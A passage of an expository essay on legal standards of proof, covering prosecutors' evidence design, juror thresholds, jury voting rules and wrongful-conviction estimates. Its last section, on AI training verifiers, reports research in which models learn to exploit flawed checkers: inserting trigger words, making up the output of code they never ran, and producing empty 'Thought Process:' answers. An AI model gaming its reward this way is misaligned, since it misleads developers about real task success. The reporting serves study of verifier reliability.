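At a 90% threshold, the judge convicts about 33% of defendants, and a tenth of those convicted are innocent, the most this threshold allows. The signal-detection courts stayed below their limit because the evidence against many defendants was well above the threshold, but this prosecutor gains nothing from evidence that strong.

The table also lacks the usual trade-off between the two errors. The stricter judge convicts fewer innocent defendants and still convicts every guilty one, because the prosecutor responds by ordering a better test. This gives courts a reason to set a higher standard than Kaplan's formula gives. A judge who thinks both errors equally bad would make 30 errors per 100 defendants if she acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. She also makes 30 errors at her preferred threshold of 50%, so the investigation does not help her. If a rule obliged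 her to require 90%, she would make only about three.

A higher threshold helps only if better tests exist. If the most accurate test available could never show guilt to be more than 85% likely, a judge who required 90% would acquit everyone, including all 30 guilty defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow also leave out the cost of testing. A prosecutor with a limited budget might drop some cases instead of paying for a more accurate test.

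When claimants can design the evidence, a court's conviction rate is a poor guide to how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) changes the example so that the prosecutor is new to the court and knows only that it convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations to get as many convictions as possible, only half of the convicted defendants were guilty and none of the acquitted ones were, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. But if every conviction was correct and everyone acquitted was almost 50% likely to be guilty, nearly 70% of all defendants could have been guilty.

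### Why the prosecutor must be tied to the result

The prosecutor in this example chooses the investigation before he knows how it will turn out and commits to reporting the result truthfully. If he could simply announce that every defendant matched, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is reasonable for prosecutors. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will readily disclose the rest. Major medical journals provide a similar safeguard by considering a randomised clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

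The prosecutor gets the same number of convictions even if he can withhold a result, as long as he cannot fake one and the judge knows which test he ordered. This is because she will assume that a missing result favours the defendant, much as the court in Hay and Spier's videotape example draws an inference when a tape is not played. This reasoning does not apply if the prosecutor secretly orders ten tests and reports only the one that matched. The example also assumes that he controls all the evidence. If an unexpected witness came forward to support the defendant, *Brady* would require the prosecutor to disclose that evidence, even though this would spoil his plan.

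Commitment may also be incomplete. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a political leader who designs a central bank's report to persuade a company to invest. The leader can sometimes replace the report with her own message without the company being able to tell. If the prosecutor could likewise replace some of his test results, he would always report a match. At a 50% threshold, the judge could still convict if he replaced up to 43% of the results. She would know that some matches were false, but he could compensate by ordering a more accurate test. At a 90% threshold, replacing just 5% of the results would stop her from convicting anyone. Even if the genuine tests never matched an innocent defendant, the replaced ones would match about 3.5 of the 70 innocent defendants, slightly more than the 3.3 that a 90% threshold allows. A court with a very high standard must therefore ensure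 that claimants can hardly ever tamper with their results.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor who must report the result of his investigation can get at least as many convictions as he could by communicating with the judge in any other way. The 60% conviction rate is therefore an upper limit for these defendants and this threshold.

### How legislatures, prosecutors and voters respond

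Daniel Epps applies similar reasoning to the whole criminal justice system in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). Defenders of Blackstone's maxim usually argue that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. Epps replies that this argument compares the errors in a single case, while a lawmaker has to compare two systems, each with its own crime rate, sentences and politics. He argues that a system that favours acquittal helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might make them worse off.

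He describes several ways this could happen. If guilty people are harder to convict, legislatures may lengthen sentences to keep up deterrence, and wrongly convicted people would serve those longer sentences too. More crime could mean more arrests and more false convictions in total, as in the car-theft example. If the public believes that courts almost never convict innocent people, a conviction will damage an innocent person's reputation more. Voters who believe this may also care less about how the system treats defendants.

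Longer sentences need not make innocent defendants worse off if they only offset a higher threshold for conviction. Suppose the signal-detection court with a d′ of 2 uses a 50% threshold and ten-year sentences. Guilty defendants serve an average of 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 years, and innocent ones about 19 months. With a 91% threshold, the court would need sentences of about 19 years to keep the average for guilty defendants at 8.4 years. The average for innocent defendants would fall to less than four months, because the court would convict so few of them. Kaplow reaches the same conclusion in his main model, where officials are equally likely to look into harmful and harmless acts. The conclusion need not hold for crimes that prompt an investigation, or if legislatures lengthen sentences by more than needed to offset the higher threshold.

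Bronsteen and Masur's reply, *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle* (2015), also emphasises how much innocent people gain from avoiding prison altogether. They cite well-being research suggesting that prisoners adapt, so that the tenth year is not nearly as bad as the first. After release, prisoners often have trouble with work, family and health, and these problems are almost as severe after one year in prison as after ten. Doubling a sentence therefore does much less than double the harm. They think an innocent defendant would be much better off if favouring acquittal reduced the defendant's chance of prison by 25% and lengthened sentences in proportion.

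Bronsteen and Masur also point out that the responses Epps describes could reduce crime. Longer sentences and broader criminal laws deter some people and keep others locked up, and a greater stigma gives people another reason not to offend. Prosecutors may also decide not to charge some innocent people whom they would have charged under a lower standard, sparing them a trial. Bronsteen and Masur conclude that nobody knows whether favouring acquittal increases crime overall. They acknowledge that the research on well-being would not necessarily support their position if favouring acquittal led to more false convictions in total.

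Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, accepts much of this criticism. He concedes he had not shown that favouring acquittal harms innocent defendants on balance, and says changing the law would be premature. He objects that Bronsteen and Masur rely on studies of people convicted in a system that claims to protect the innocent, where a conviction may carry more stigma than it would elsewhere. He still maintains that the harm each error does in a single case cannot settle how a whole system should treat errors. Kaplow's model supports him on this but does not show that the standard should be lower.

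Epps's argument about politics is harder to test. He suggests that voters might treat defendants better if they thought courts could convict people like themselves by mistake. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports surveys of more than 12,000 people, in which most Americans considered false convictions and false acquittals equally serious. Voters with that view might well support harsher laws when they see guilty people go free, as Epps fears. But they already give false convictions less weight than Blackstone did, so it is less clear that hearing about more false convictions would make them more lenient.

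Prosecutors can respond to a high standard of proof by charging fewer people. The American judge Alex Kozinski (2015), in *Criminal Law 2.0*, observes that very few criminal defendants go free after a trial, and asks whether the heavy burden of proof keeps prosecutors from charging many guilty people. If it does, the number of acquittals greatly understates how many guilty people the standard protects.

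Charging decisions may also affect rich and poor defendants differently. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, defends Blackstone's maxim partly because he thinks it promotes equality. As Epps summarises the argument, a lower standard would bring more borderline cases to court. Overworked public defenders would then have less time for each poor client, while wealthy defendants could still pay for good lawyers. Epps replies that the high standard may already favour the wealthy, since prosecutors may avoid charging people whose lawyers could exploit any doubt. Lowering it would expose some of these wealthy people to prosecution, but also some poorer people who now escape it. He accepts that the effect on inequality depends on how many people in each group prosecutors would then charge.

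## Checking that fact-finders apply the standard

Jurors apply the standard of proof in private and usually give no reasons. If lawmakers intend jurors to convict only with at least 91% certainty, but jurors convict at 65%, any prediction based on 91% will be wrong. Researchers have therefore asked judges and jurors what the standards mean to them, and have varied the instructions in mock trials to see whether verdicts change. Others have tried to estimate how many real verdicts are wrong.

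### The numbers judges and jurors give

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared judges with jurors and students. About 350 American judges gave a figure for reasonable doubt in a postal survey. The 69 jurors were on jury duty in Illinois, and the 88 students were taking sociology classes. Both groups listened to a recorded homicide trial, discussed it in small juries and then answered the same questions as the judges. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely it would have to be that a defendant had committed the act before they would find him guilty, and did the same for the civil standard. The table shows the average answers as percentages.

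| | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 89% | 79% | 89% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 77% | 76% |

The jurors hardly distinguished between the two standards. By Kaplan's formula, a civil juror who requires 77% treats a mistaken win for the plaintiff as more than three times as bad as a mistaken win for the defendant, although the two sides are supposed to share the risk about equally. In a reply, *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, the legal scholar Ralph Winter suspected that jurors knew the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" from television and applied it in civil cases. He proposed telling them that it belongs only to criminal trials and that the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

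Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. Of the 69 jurors, 25 said they would need to be completely certain before convicting, while 17 would have convicted at 60% certainty or less. The jurors' median answer was also higher for murder (95%) than for petty theft (75%), even though the law sets the same standard for both.

Jurors may also convict on a lower probability of guilt than they say they require. Before discussing the case, each juror gave a verdict and a probability of guilt, some starting with the verdict and others with the probability. Among those who voted guilty, the average probability was 78% for jurors who gave the verdict first and 68% for jurors who gave the probability first. Both figures are below 79%, the average standard that the jurors as a whole later gave.

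Later surveys of judges produced similar averages. McCauliff sent questionnaires to all federal judges for an article published in 1982, and the 171 who put a figure on reasonable doubt gave an average of 90%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, conducted at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. Their answers averaged 90% for reasonable doubt, 73% for clear and convincing evidence and 54% for a preponderance.

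These averages are close to the thresholds that scholars usually assume, but individual judges differ. In 1978 Judge Jack Weinstein, of a federal trial court in New York, published his colleagues' answers, which ranged from 76% to 95%. Judges may also give the threshold they think is legally correct, even if they apply a different one in court.

### Whether the wording changes verdicts

In 1985 the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether mock jurors follow a standard better if it is stated as a number. Students decided civil cases under one of the three American standards, which they read either in legal language or as a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the standard had no effect on verdicts when it was defined in legal language, but higher percentages led to more verdicts for the defendant.

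Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, attributes the difference to the scale. A juror who hears "71%" knows where it lies between 0 and 100, but "clear and convincing" has no such endpoints. The evidence is less clear on whether adding a number to the legal wording is enough. The review counts these combined definitions among those that worked, but the summary of the 1985 experiments reported that they did not work.

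These experiments show that people can apply a stricter rule when they recognise it as stricter, but not that their probability estimates are accurate. If a juror is 95% sure of guilt in cases where only 80% of defendants are guilty, the juror will follow a 91% rule exactly by convicting them all, yet one in five of those convicted will be innocent.

Some differences in wording do seem to matter. In a 1976 study of 645 students by Kerr and colleagues, mock jurors convicted less often when the judge defined reasonable doubt as practically any doubt than when he called it a substantial doubt. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects.

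Results are less consistent for instructions that courts actually use. In a 1996 experiment with 480 adults in six-person juries, Horowitz and Kirkpatrick found that telling jurors they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt produced the strictest interpretation of the standard. Koch and Devine found in 1999 that the same instruction led to more guilty verdicts than leaving the standard undefined. Aimone, Hudja and colleagues (2023) compared the markedly different definitions used in Wisconsin and West Virginia with no definition. In their preregistered experiment, people required similar amounts of evidence in all three conditions.

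Leaving "reasonable doubt" undefined does not ensure that jurors apply a high standard. The Legal Watchdog (2018), a blog by one of the researchers involved, describes mock-jury studies in which people convicted at about the same rate under the undefined standard as under the two civil standards. Nearly everyone who thought that more than 65% of the evidence favoured the prosecution voted guilty, and nearly everyone who put the figure below 60% voted not guilty. These figures suggest that many people decide by asking which side has clearly more evidence. They do not show that jurors convict at 65% certainty, because a share of the evidence is not the same as a probability of guilt.

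In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson tested two definitions of reasonable doubt. Fifteen American states use one or the other. One describes proof that a person would be willing to act on in the most important affairs of life. The other describes a doubt that would make a person hesitate to act in such affairs. The participants were 200 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Britain, all eligible for jury service. Fifty read each definition, and the other 100 read mixtures of the two.

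People who read about proof gave an average of 89% when asked for a percentage, and those who read about doubt gave 40%. Dhami and colleagues also had people rate how well every percentage from 0 to 100 fitted the phrase they had read. The best-fitting percentages averaged 95% for proof and 79% for doubt. They conclude that the definition based on doubt lowers the standard, even though courts have generally preferred it.

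The two groups answered different questions, however. One said how much *proof* would make them willing to find someone guilty, and the other said how much *doubt* would make them hesitate. A person who hesitates at 40% doubt might still insist on being more than 60% sure, so the 40% is not a threshold for conviction. The second method has the same problem because people imagined each percentage in front of the word "proof" or "doubt". Comparing verdicts on the same case would be better evidence.

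Colorado revised its model jury instruction in 2022 to mention a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, a preprint, compared five instructions in a study of 896 Americans. Adding the "real possibility" sentence to an otherwise identical instruction made people significantly more confident of guilt. The Colorado instruction also produced the highest proportion of guilty verdicts, but the researchers present that only as a description of their sample. More than a third of participants thought the sentence gave the defence some burden of proof. An instruction meant to explain the standard may therefore also change what jurors believe about the burden.

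Colorado's courts have not treated the new template as a reason to overturn convictions. Colorado Politics (2025) reported an appeal in which the trial judge had used a version that no longer told jurors they could consider a lack of evidence. Most of the panel thought the judge should have told jurors they could, but upheld the convictions because nothing in the instruction forbade jurors from considering it.

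Instructions can also have benefits that conviction rates don't measure. *Effects of judicial instructions and juror characteristics* tested the English instruction that jurors must be "sure" of guilt and the American "firmly convinced" instruction, comparing each with no definition. "Sure" made people's interpretations vary less, and "firmly convinced" improved their understanding. Neither made people more confident in applying the standard.

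### Why courts still avoid numbers

An appeal in Washington, D.C. shows how courts can misuse numbers. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery victim identified a boy from photographs and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. The appeals court voted two to one to reverse the finding of guilt. Relying on Simon and Mahan's work, it reasoned that very few judges, if any, would accept an 80% probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

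The survey does not support that statement, because almost a third of its judges named a threshold of 80% or lower. The victim's rating was also not a probability of guilt, since a witness's confidence can be too high or too low. The dissenting judge called the attempt to put a number on the standard "a search for fool's gold". *Legal Standards By The Numbers* also quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thought numerical probabilities useful in gambling and scientific research but unlikely to help a jury deliberate.

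More than 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed having jurors estimate a probability and letting the court work out the verdict from it. They said that numbers could not capture everything that goes into a finding of guilt, and that jurors already understood the standards. The jurors' answers about civil cases undermine the second claim. But 62% of the jurors and 69% of the students wanted to keep the existing system too.

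Asking fact-finders for a probability may affect their verdict. Of Simon and Mahan's jurors who gave a verdict first, 51% voted guilty before deliberating, compared with 38% of those who gave a probability first. Among students, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups were small enough that chance could explain either difference, but the same pattern appeared after deliberation. Simon and Mahan had not expected it and suggested that estimating a probability makes people more cautious.

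In *R v Lifchus* (1997), a fraud case, the trial judge had told jurors to give "reasonable doubt" its everyday meaning. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was not enough, upheld an order for a new trial and wrote a model instruction that explains the standard in words. Under that instruction, a reasonable doubt is based on reason and common sense, not on sympathy or prejudice, and is not imaginary or frivolous. Jurors need not be absolutely certain of guilt, but they must acquit if they think the defendant is only probably guilty. The court also advised judges not to compare the verdict to important decisions in jurors' own lives. Both instructions that Dhami and colleagues tested rely on that comparison.

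This wording rules out 51% and 100% but leaves open most of the range between them. In *R v Starr* (2000), the same court added that the standard is much closer to absolute certainty than to the balance of probabilities. If absolute certainty is 100% and the balance of probabilities is 50%, the standard must be above 75%, which still allows very different standards.

Some American courts discourage judges from explaining reasonable doubt to jurors. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin prohibits trial judges from defining it, a rule that Buisman (2024) argues is unconstitutional. The federal judge Jon Newman, in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, notes that many other appeals courts have cautioned trial judges against explaining the phrase, which he finds astonishing. A ban prevents badly worded definitions, but it leaves each juror to choose a standard,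 and the standards chosen by the jurors in Illinois ranged from less than 50% to 100%.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* summarises Harry Saunders's argument that this variation denies defendants equal protection of the law, because two juries could reach different verdicts on the same facts. Saunders proposed a numerical standard. When he surveyed 130 college-educated business professionals, their answers ranged from 50% to 99.9%, even after some training in probability.

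### Changing the number of votes

A legislature can also make convictions harder to obtain by requiring more jurors to agree, without changing the jury instructions. Since *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), all American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that unanimity can put innocent defendants at greater risk, even though it gives every juror a veto, if jurors consider when their votes would decide the verdict.

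Suppose half of defendants are guilty, and each of twelve jurors privately gets a clue that is right 80% of the time. Each juror wants to convict only if they are at least 90% sure the defendant is guilty. They vote without talking to each other, and anything short of twelve guilty votes is an acquittal.

A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven are following their clues, there are eleven clues for guilt against one for innocence, and the defendant is almost certainly guilty. The juror should therefore ignore the clue and vote guilty. But if every juror did so, the other eleven votes would provide no evidence of guilt. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with a clue of innocence vote guilty about 58% of the time, which makes the other eleven guilty votes just informative enough for such a juror to be 90% sure of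 guilt.

When conviction requires seven votes out of twelve, jurors have no reason to ignore their clues. A juror's vote decides the case when the others split six to five for guilt. If that juror's clue points to innocence, the evidence is evenly balanced, and if it points to guilt, guilt is 94% likely.

| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 votes, every juror follows the clue | almost none | 93% |
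| All 12 votes, jurors vote strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 votes | 0.4% | 2% |

In the model, strategic voting makes a unanimity rule produce more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than a bare majority rule. This result depends on jurors not sharing what they know. Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that if jurors can take a straw poll first, they can pool their clues and vote on the combined evidence. He also noted that a jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the prosecutor can then try again. The model also assumes that jurors have independent clues, while real jurors all hear the same witnesses and can all be misled by the same one.

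Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument with groups of three or six, using coloured balls as evidence. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. But larger groups convicted fewer innocent "defendants" under unanimity than smaller ones, although the model predicted they would convict more. The experiment supports the model's account of individual votes more than its conclusion about verdicts.

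Discussion may matter more than strategy. In Simon and Mahan's study, the share of jurors voting guilty fell during deliberation from 51% to 32% among those who had given a verdict first, and from 38% to 19% among the rest. Of the ten juries, five acquitted, four could not agree and one convicted.

Scotland has recently changed both its verdicts and its voting rule. Its criminal juries have fifteen members, and for a long time eight votes were enough to convict. Jurors could also choose between two acquittals, "not guilty" and "not proven", which had the same legal effect. Critics thought "not proven" confused jurors and left victims and defendants without a clear answer. Defenders saw it as a safeguard in a system where a bare majority could convict.

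The Scottish Government commissioned a mock-jury study before deciding what to do. Ormston and colleagues (2019) showed a filmed rape or assault trial to 64 juries (969 jurors). They varied the size of the jury, the number of verdicts and whether the jury had to be unanimous. Jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, and also when the jury had to be unanimous. Jurors disagreed about what "not proven" meant and how it differed from "not guilty".

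Abolishing "not proven" alone would therefore probably have produced more convictions. In September 2025 the Scottish Parliament passed a law that abolishes that verdict and raises the majority needed to convict to two-thirds, or ten votes out of fifteen. The government originally proposed eight votes out of twelve.

If fifteen jurors each judged correctly 70% of the time, independently, raising the votes needed to convict from eight to ten would cut the share of innocent defendants convicted from 5% to 0.4% and raise the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 5% to 28%. Real jurors discuss the same evidence, so their mistakes tend to coincide and the effect should be smaller. The mock trials don't show how far the two Scottish changes offset each other, because they compared a bare majority with unanimity and did not test a two-thirds rule.

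### Counting errors without knowing the truth

Mock trials can show that a rule changes verdicts, but not how often real courts get it wrong. Exonerations provide a starting point for estimating that. Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, followed 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated.

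That figure is too low because most people leave death row, often for a life sentence, and lawyers and courts then examine their cases much less closely. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. They estimated that 4.1% of prisoners would have been exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution, with a margin of uncertainty from 2.8% to 5.2%. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, since some innocent prisoners would never clear their names.

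The 4.1% figure estimates the share of people sentenced to death who are innocent. It doesn't measure the share of innocent defendants in capital cases whom juries convict, or the error rate for burglary, where nobody re-examines the evidence for decades.

Other researchers have estimated wrongful conviction rates using DNA and prisoners' own accounts. Walsh and colleagues (2017) studied old Virginia cases in which laboratories had kept biological evidence, and estimated that 11.6% of the sexual assault convictions were wrongful. Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2019) asked Pennsylvania prisoners about their convictions and estimated that 6% of convictions leading to prison were false. Their estimates ranged from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. Some prisoners may deny crimes they committed, especially heavily stigmatized ones, so the higher figures may reflect denial more than innocence.

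These estimates all concern convicted people. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) shows how to estimate both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, using a study in which trial judges recorded the verdict they would have given. Judge and jury agreed in about 77% of cases. In the rest, one of them must have been wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Suppose the judge and jury are each correct with the same probability, *a*, and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77. This gives an accuracy of about 87%, or one wrong verdict in eight. The true accuracy is probably lower, because the same misleading witness can fool both judge and jury, and their shared mistake then counts as agreement.

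With stronger assumptions, Spencer also estimated the two kinds of error separately. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of the guilty ones, and that 10% of the convictions were false. These figures imply that about 72% of the defendants were guilty. Of every 1,000 defendants, juries would then falsely convict about 69 and falsely acquit about 101, or about one and a half false acquittals for each false conviction, which is far below Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

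| Estimate | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 4.1% innocent | People sentenced to death |
| Walsh and colleagues | 11.6% innocent | Sexual assault convictions in old Virginia cases |
| Loeffler and colleagues | 6% innocent | Pennsylvania convictions leading to prison |
| Spencer | 10% innocent | Jury convictions in his sample |
| Spencer | 25% convicted | Innocent defendants in his sample |
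| Spencer | 14% acquitted | Guilty defendants in his sample |

Spencer's error rates also allow a rough check on the standard jurors apply. In the signal-detection model, juries with these error rates would have a d′ of about 1.75. If they took the base rate into account, they would convict whenever guilt was more than about 65% likely. Spencer's estimate of the false conviction rate has a standard error of seven percentage points, but even if the rate were two standard errors lower, at 11%, the implied threshold would be about 76%. Both figures are well below the 90% that judges name. They rest on a sample that Spencer does not regard as representative and on a model that treats evidence as a single score, so they are a reason to investigate further but do not establish how likely guilt must be for jurors to convict.

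False acquittals are harder to count because nobody has much reason to look for them. A guilty person who has gone free, unlike an innocent prisoner, does not want the case reopened. American prosecutors generally cannot retry someone after an acquittal, so they gain little from retesting old evidence. Researchers have no register of false acquittals to which they could apply Gross's method. Many guilty people also avoid conviction without a trial, and a total that includes them, as Laudan's does, does not measure what juries do.

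A false acquittal is poor evidence that a jury misapplied the standard, because some guilty people will go free under a high standard even when jurors follow it exactly. To find out whether jurors demand more proof than the standard requires, researchers would need to know how strong the trial evidence was as well as who was guilty.

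## Setting the standard for a checker that trains an AI

When developers use a checker's verdicts to train an AI model, each verdict changes what the model does next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker, called a verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. Kaplow would choose a court's standard of proof by its effect on people's conduct, and developers use verdicts in training only to change the model's conduct.

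### How a false acceptance spreads

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong but use a trick, such as a particular phrase, that makes the verifier always accept them. The other 99% are right half the time, and the verifier judges them correctly. It therefore rewards outputs that use the trick twice as often as the others. If each round of training doubles the odds that an output uses the trick, those odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds.

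| Round | Outputs that use the trick | Outputs the verifier accepts | Outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% |

A developer who watched only the rewards would think the model was improving.

False rejections often do less damage than false acceptances because the model can find another right answer that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejects "1/2" but accepts "0.5", training leads the model to write fewer fractions and more decimals, and its accuracy need not fall.

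The example assumes that the model does not get better at the other 99% of its outputs. The trick earns no more reward than a right answer, so its share grows only at the expense of rejected answers. If training made right answers more common just as quickly, the trick would never exceed about 2% of outputs. It comes to dominate the outputs when it is easier to learn than the task. That is plausible for a phrase that works on every problem, since the right answer to one problem seldom solves another.

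### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse verifiers whose mistakes are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average reward equal to the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one earns the false acceptance rate. The difference between the two rates, which they call J, determines what the model learns. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, it falls at the speed

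η × (J/σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise affects how quickly the model learns but not where it ends up, or "rate, not fate". When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code with random errors added to its rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

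Deterrence in Rizzolli and Saraceno's model depends on the same difference. A very strict standard can shrink that difference both in court and in training. Suppose a verifier had the same error rates as the earlier signal-detection court with a d′ of 2. By Rad's formula, a model that gets half its answers right would learn about a quarter more slowly at a 91% threshold than at a 50% one.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%. It rose to 76% when they left the rewards alone. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was still positive.

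False acceptances also seem to harm training somewhat more than false rejections at the same J. In Rad's experiments with a J of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. In theory, all three would eventually reach the same score, but real training has a limited budget.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

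Many verifiers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such systematic errors affect training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could plant errors in the verifier and still know how many answers were right. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems.

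Some of the altered verifiers rejected right answers because of their format or language. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number or contained a chosen word. The table shows how many of 500 new problems each model solved after training, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
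| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
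| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then got better at the sums, though later than usual. However, OLMo lost about nine points when it had to use the formula mark, so false rejections can still lower a model's performance even when it can avoid them.

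Systematic false acceptances did much more harm. When the verifier tolerated near misses, it accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. When the word "Certainly" triggered false acceptances, the models usually put it in front of otherwise normal working, and accuracy again levelled off. When the trigger was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. This replaced the working that led to right answers, so accuracy collapsed.

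Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases to find out which triggers are dangerous. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of answers and "let me verify" in 6%, and answers containing either phrase were slightly worse. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions and got 2% of its answers right. Accepting any answer containing "let me verify" did almost no harm, because the phrase was rare enough to disappear before the model learned to exploit it.

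The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these results. In one comparison, one verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The pattern held in repeat runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but it has exceptions. A model trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Accepting answers of a certain length usually only delayed learning, because the models had trouble producing answers of the right length. The "python" trick also stopped spreading when the verifier accepted it only half the time, because ordinary working earns more reward once the model can solve more than half of the problems.

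### Leaky tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, so real verifiers might behave differently. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with errors already present in a widely used set of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and a program that passes them can still be wrong. Another project has written about a hundred extra tests for each. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests as the verifier for some copies and the extra tests for the others. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference would count as harmful.

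On 292 new exercises, the models trained with the extra tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points, half the difference Zhang had defined as harmful. But the original tests had overstated progress, producing rewards 8.37 percentage points more often during training.

About 9% of the rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and found that about 48% were wrong. The others included correct programs that failed because the extra tests were faulty. Counting all of them as false acceptances would have roughly doubled the number of false acceptances found.

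The false acceptances did not increase over 400 steps. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although a moderate increase in one of them could easily have gone undetected. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without causing new ones.

The spreading-error example suggests why. A wrong program that passes one exercise's tests earns the same reward as a right program, so training does not favor it over the right one. The wrong program is also useless on the next exercise, whereas "Certainly" worked on every sum. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and brief training. A larger model might discover a trick that works across many exercises, such as altering the tests.

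Other real verifiers have flaws that a model can exploit on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to accept answers beginning with a phrase that sounded like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

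### Giving rejected answers a second look

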